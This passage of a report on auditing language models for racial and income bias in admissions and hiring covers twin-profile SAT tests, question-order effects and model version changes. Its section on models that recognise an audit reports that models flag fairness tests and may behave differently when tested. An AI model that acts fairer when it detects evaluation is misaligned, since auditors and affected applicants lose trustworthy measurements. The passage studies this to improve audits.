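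Another apparent effect came from a mistake in the design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants' ratings. But they had not spread the names evenly over the applications. The applications that had Black names in the reworded test had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, and those with white names had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06.

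These checks guard against different faults. Only the last one in the table would reveal a misread scale, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not use it.

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Planting a difference in the results | statistics that miss or distort a gap |
| Calculating the smallest detectable effect | too few decisions |
| Rotating the order of candidates | an advantage for whoever comes first |
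| Giving every group the same applications | unequal qualifications that look like bias |
| Planting a difference in merit | scores that the model misreads or ignores |

A difference planted in the rankings enters the data after the model has read the applications, so the audit would find it just as easily if the model had misread every patient's blood pressure. The five models never tied sets of candidates of varying quality, which is some evidence that they responded to merit. The published results do not show whether they ranked the stronger candidates higher.

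Researchers can also plant a fault in the model. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits that check whether a model saw a test's questions in training. It trained models on 100 of the audited questions, held back another 100 for comparison, and ran the audit to see how much the audit missed. An admissions auditor could do something similar by telling the model to treat a fee waiver as worth an extra 100 SAT points. If the audit works, its estimate of the waiver's worth should rise by about 100 points, though the model may not follow the instruction exactly.

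### Twin applicants 100 points apart

To test how a model interprets SAT scores, a researcher has to give it applications with a known difference in scores. The simplest way is to make two copies of a profile that differ only in the SAT total, such as 1200 and 1300, and submit them in separate prompts. *Can AI Judge You?* used a similar method for hiring, with 210 résumés whose qualifications differed in known ways. Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and paired résumés to check that the intended order was right. A higher SAT score is obviously better, but how much 100 points should matter depends on the college.

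For the evaluator used earlier to illustrate cutoffs, the log-odds of admitting an applicant rise by 1 for every 100 SAT points. Suppose one version applies the correct standard for each tier, giving an applicant an even chance of admission at 1450 in the top tier, 1300 in the middle tier and 1150 in the third. A second reads the SAT correctly but applies a standard of 1200 everywhere. A third has the correct standards but treats scores as if they were out of 2400. The table shows how many percentage points the extra 100 SAT points add to the admit rate.

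| Evaluator | College tier | 1000 to 1100 | 1200 to 1300 | 1400 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the scale and the colleges | top | 1.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Knows the scale and the colleges | middle | 7.2 | 23.1 | 15.0 |
| Knows the scale and the colleges | third | 19.5 | 19.5 | 4.7 |
| Knows the scale, same standard everywhere | any | 15.0 | 23.1 | 7.2 |
| Reads scores as out of 2400 | top | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
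| Reads scores as out of 2400 | middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Reads scores as out of 2400 | third | 0.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

A single pair of twins can mislead because even the well-informed evaluator barely responds to the difference between 1000 and 1100 at a top-tier college, where it would reject nearly all applicants with either score. It can be identified because its strongest response shifts to lower scores as the colleges become less selective. The evaluator with a single standard responds most strongly to the same scores in every tier, and the one that uses the wrong scale always responds most strongly at the top of the range.

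An evaluator that reads the scale correctly but is extremely strict would produce much the same results as one that uses the wrong scale. Asking the evaluator directly for the SAT's range helps to distinguish the two, so the knowledge check is still useful alongside the twins.

A practical version could start with 100 base profiles, create seven versions of each with SAT totals from 1000 to 1600, and send every version to four colleges in each of three tiers. This takes 100 × 7 × 12 = 8,400 prompts per model, less than 1% of the decisions each model made in the main admissions audit. It would give 400 decisions for each combination of score and tier. For the well-informed evaluator at top-tier colleges, detecting the difference between 1200 and 1300 takes roughly 150 decisions at each score, and detecting the difference between 1000 and 1100 takes about 900.

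The researcher should also count the pairs in which the model admits only the lower-scoring twin. Raising a score should not turn an admission into a rejection, so these reversals show how erratic the decisions are. Reordering the details in a profile without changing them gives another measure of this instability. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) recommends reporting such a noise floor in every audit, because a group difference no larger than the model's ordinary variation is not evidence of bias.

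A college's admissions policy can serve as another control. One top-tier college said it did not consider test scores, so a model that knew this policy would treat the twins alike there. At the other colleges, the model should respond to one twin's extra test points.

The same pairs can measure how much a group cue is worth to a model. If the researcher gives the fee waiver to the lower-scoring twin and the model admits both twins equally often, the waiver is worth 100 points to that model. If the model still admits the higher-scoring twin more often, the waiver is worth less than 100 points.

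### Whether asking first changes the answers

A knowledge check could affect the audit that follows it in the same conversation. Question order affects people's answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, but 57% did when asked about Al Gore first.

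*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found a related effect in all 22 language models tested. The experiment inserted a "yes" or "no" into the conversation as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport. It then asked another question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Changing the inserted answer shifted the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Mistral 7B v0.3 and 0.06 for Gemma 2 9B. All three were evaluators in the admissions study.

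The direction of the shift is hard to predict, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. For Llama, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" less likely in about four out of five pairs of questions. In one small Qwen model, an earlier "yes" made a later one more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt gave the model the role of a survey respondent, but in 81% when the role was an assistant.

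Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them, and none of the questions concerned admissions, so the size of the effect in an audit is unknown. The effect would probably change few clear decisions. In about two-thirds of the pairs Armstrong tested with chat-trained models, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. But a small shift could change decisions on borderline applicants.

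Separate sessions prevent the problem if the system has no memory feature that carries over earlier answers. The decision prompts that Nghiem and colleagues published contain only the role, the profile and the instructions, so their knowledge check should not have influenced the decisions. To measure the effect, a researcher could run a few hundred of the twin profiles twice, once with the questions and answers at the start of the conversation and once without.

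### Models that recognize an audit

In separate sessions, Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what an earlier request was for. When the request contained four applications that differed only in the names, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

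A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In Lukk's study, models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. The differences between racial groups averaged $36 when the requests were otherwise identical and $121 when they also described different situations, which made the test less obvious.

However, recognition may not be the cause. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models ranked all four applications equally when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighborhood differed. They also called those requests fairness tests 89% of the time. Equal ranks are a reasonable response to equally good applications, so the experiment can't show whether the models were responding to equal quality or trying to look fair.

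How researchers ask about recognition also affects the answer. For sets with varied profiles and no group contrast, the models picked the fairness option 74% of the time when choosing from a list, but mentioned fairness or bias only 5% of the time when describing the sets in their own words. The list seems to have suggested the answer. For single applications, none of the models' own descriptions mentioned a fairness test.

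These results favor showing one twin per prompt. Showing both twins side by side would make the comparison obvious, and including a knowledge check in the same conversation might too.

### Repeating the checks for each version

A model's successor can pass the same knowledge check and still make different decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back job applicants. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The table shows results for two model families. A negative gap means fewer callbacks for Black names.

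| Model | Release | Callback rate | Gap for Black names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | +0.2 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favored white names and the only one that significantly favored men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no significant racial gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they trained later models to behave, but the audit did not test this explanation. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether other models from that year had the same bias.

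The callback rates changed as much as the gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo's odds ratio for a Black name was about 0.77. If it had called back half the applicants instead of 91%, the same odds ratio would have produced a gap of −6.5 points, about three times as large. A different callback cutoff can therefore explain part of a change in the gap between versions. But it can't reverse the direction of a fixed preference, so it doesn't explain why the gap changed direction from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini.

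A model's cutoff can also change with the task. Llama 3.1 8B called back 42% of these job applicants but rejected nearly everyone when giving one-word decisions in the admissions study, so checking its cutoff in one field would have been a poor guide to its cutoff in the other.

Settings can also matter. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on decisions about pain treatment, varying features such as numerical precision and whether the model reasoned before answering. None of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction, but the share of responses giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. The software and prompt format also varied, so differences between the models may not explain the whole range.

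An auditor should therefore record the exact version, prompt and settings, and repeat the knowledge questions and the twin test whenever any of them changes. If the model's response to 100 SAT points has shifted, the old estimate of bias may no longer apply, and the full audit needs repeating. An unchanged response is less conclusive, because a new version could respond to scores as before but treat a fee waiver differently. The auditor should therefore still rerun at least a sample of the matched profiles with and without the cue, large enough to detect the smallest gap that would matter to the college.
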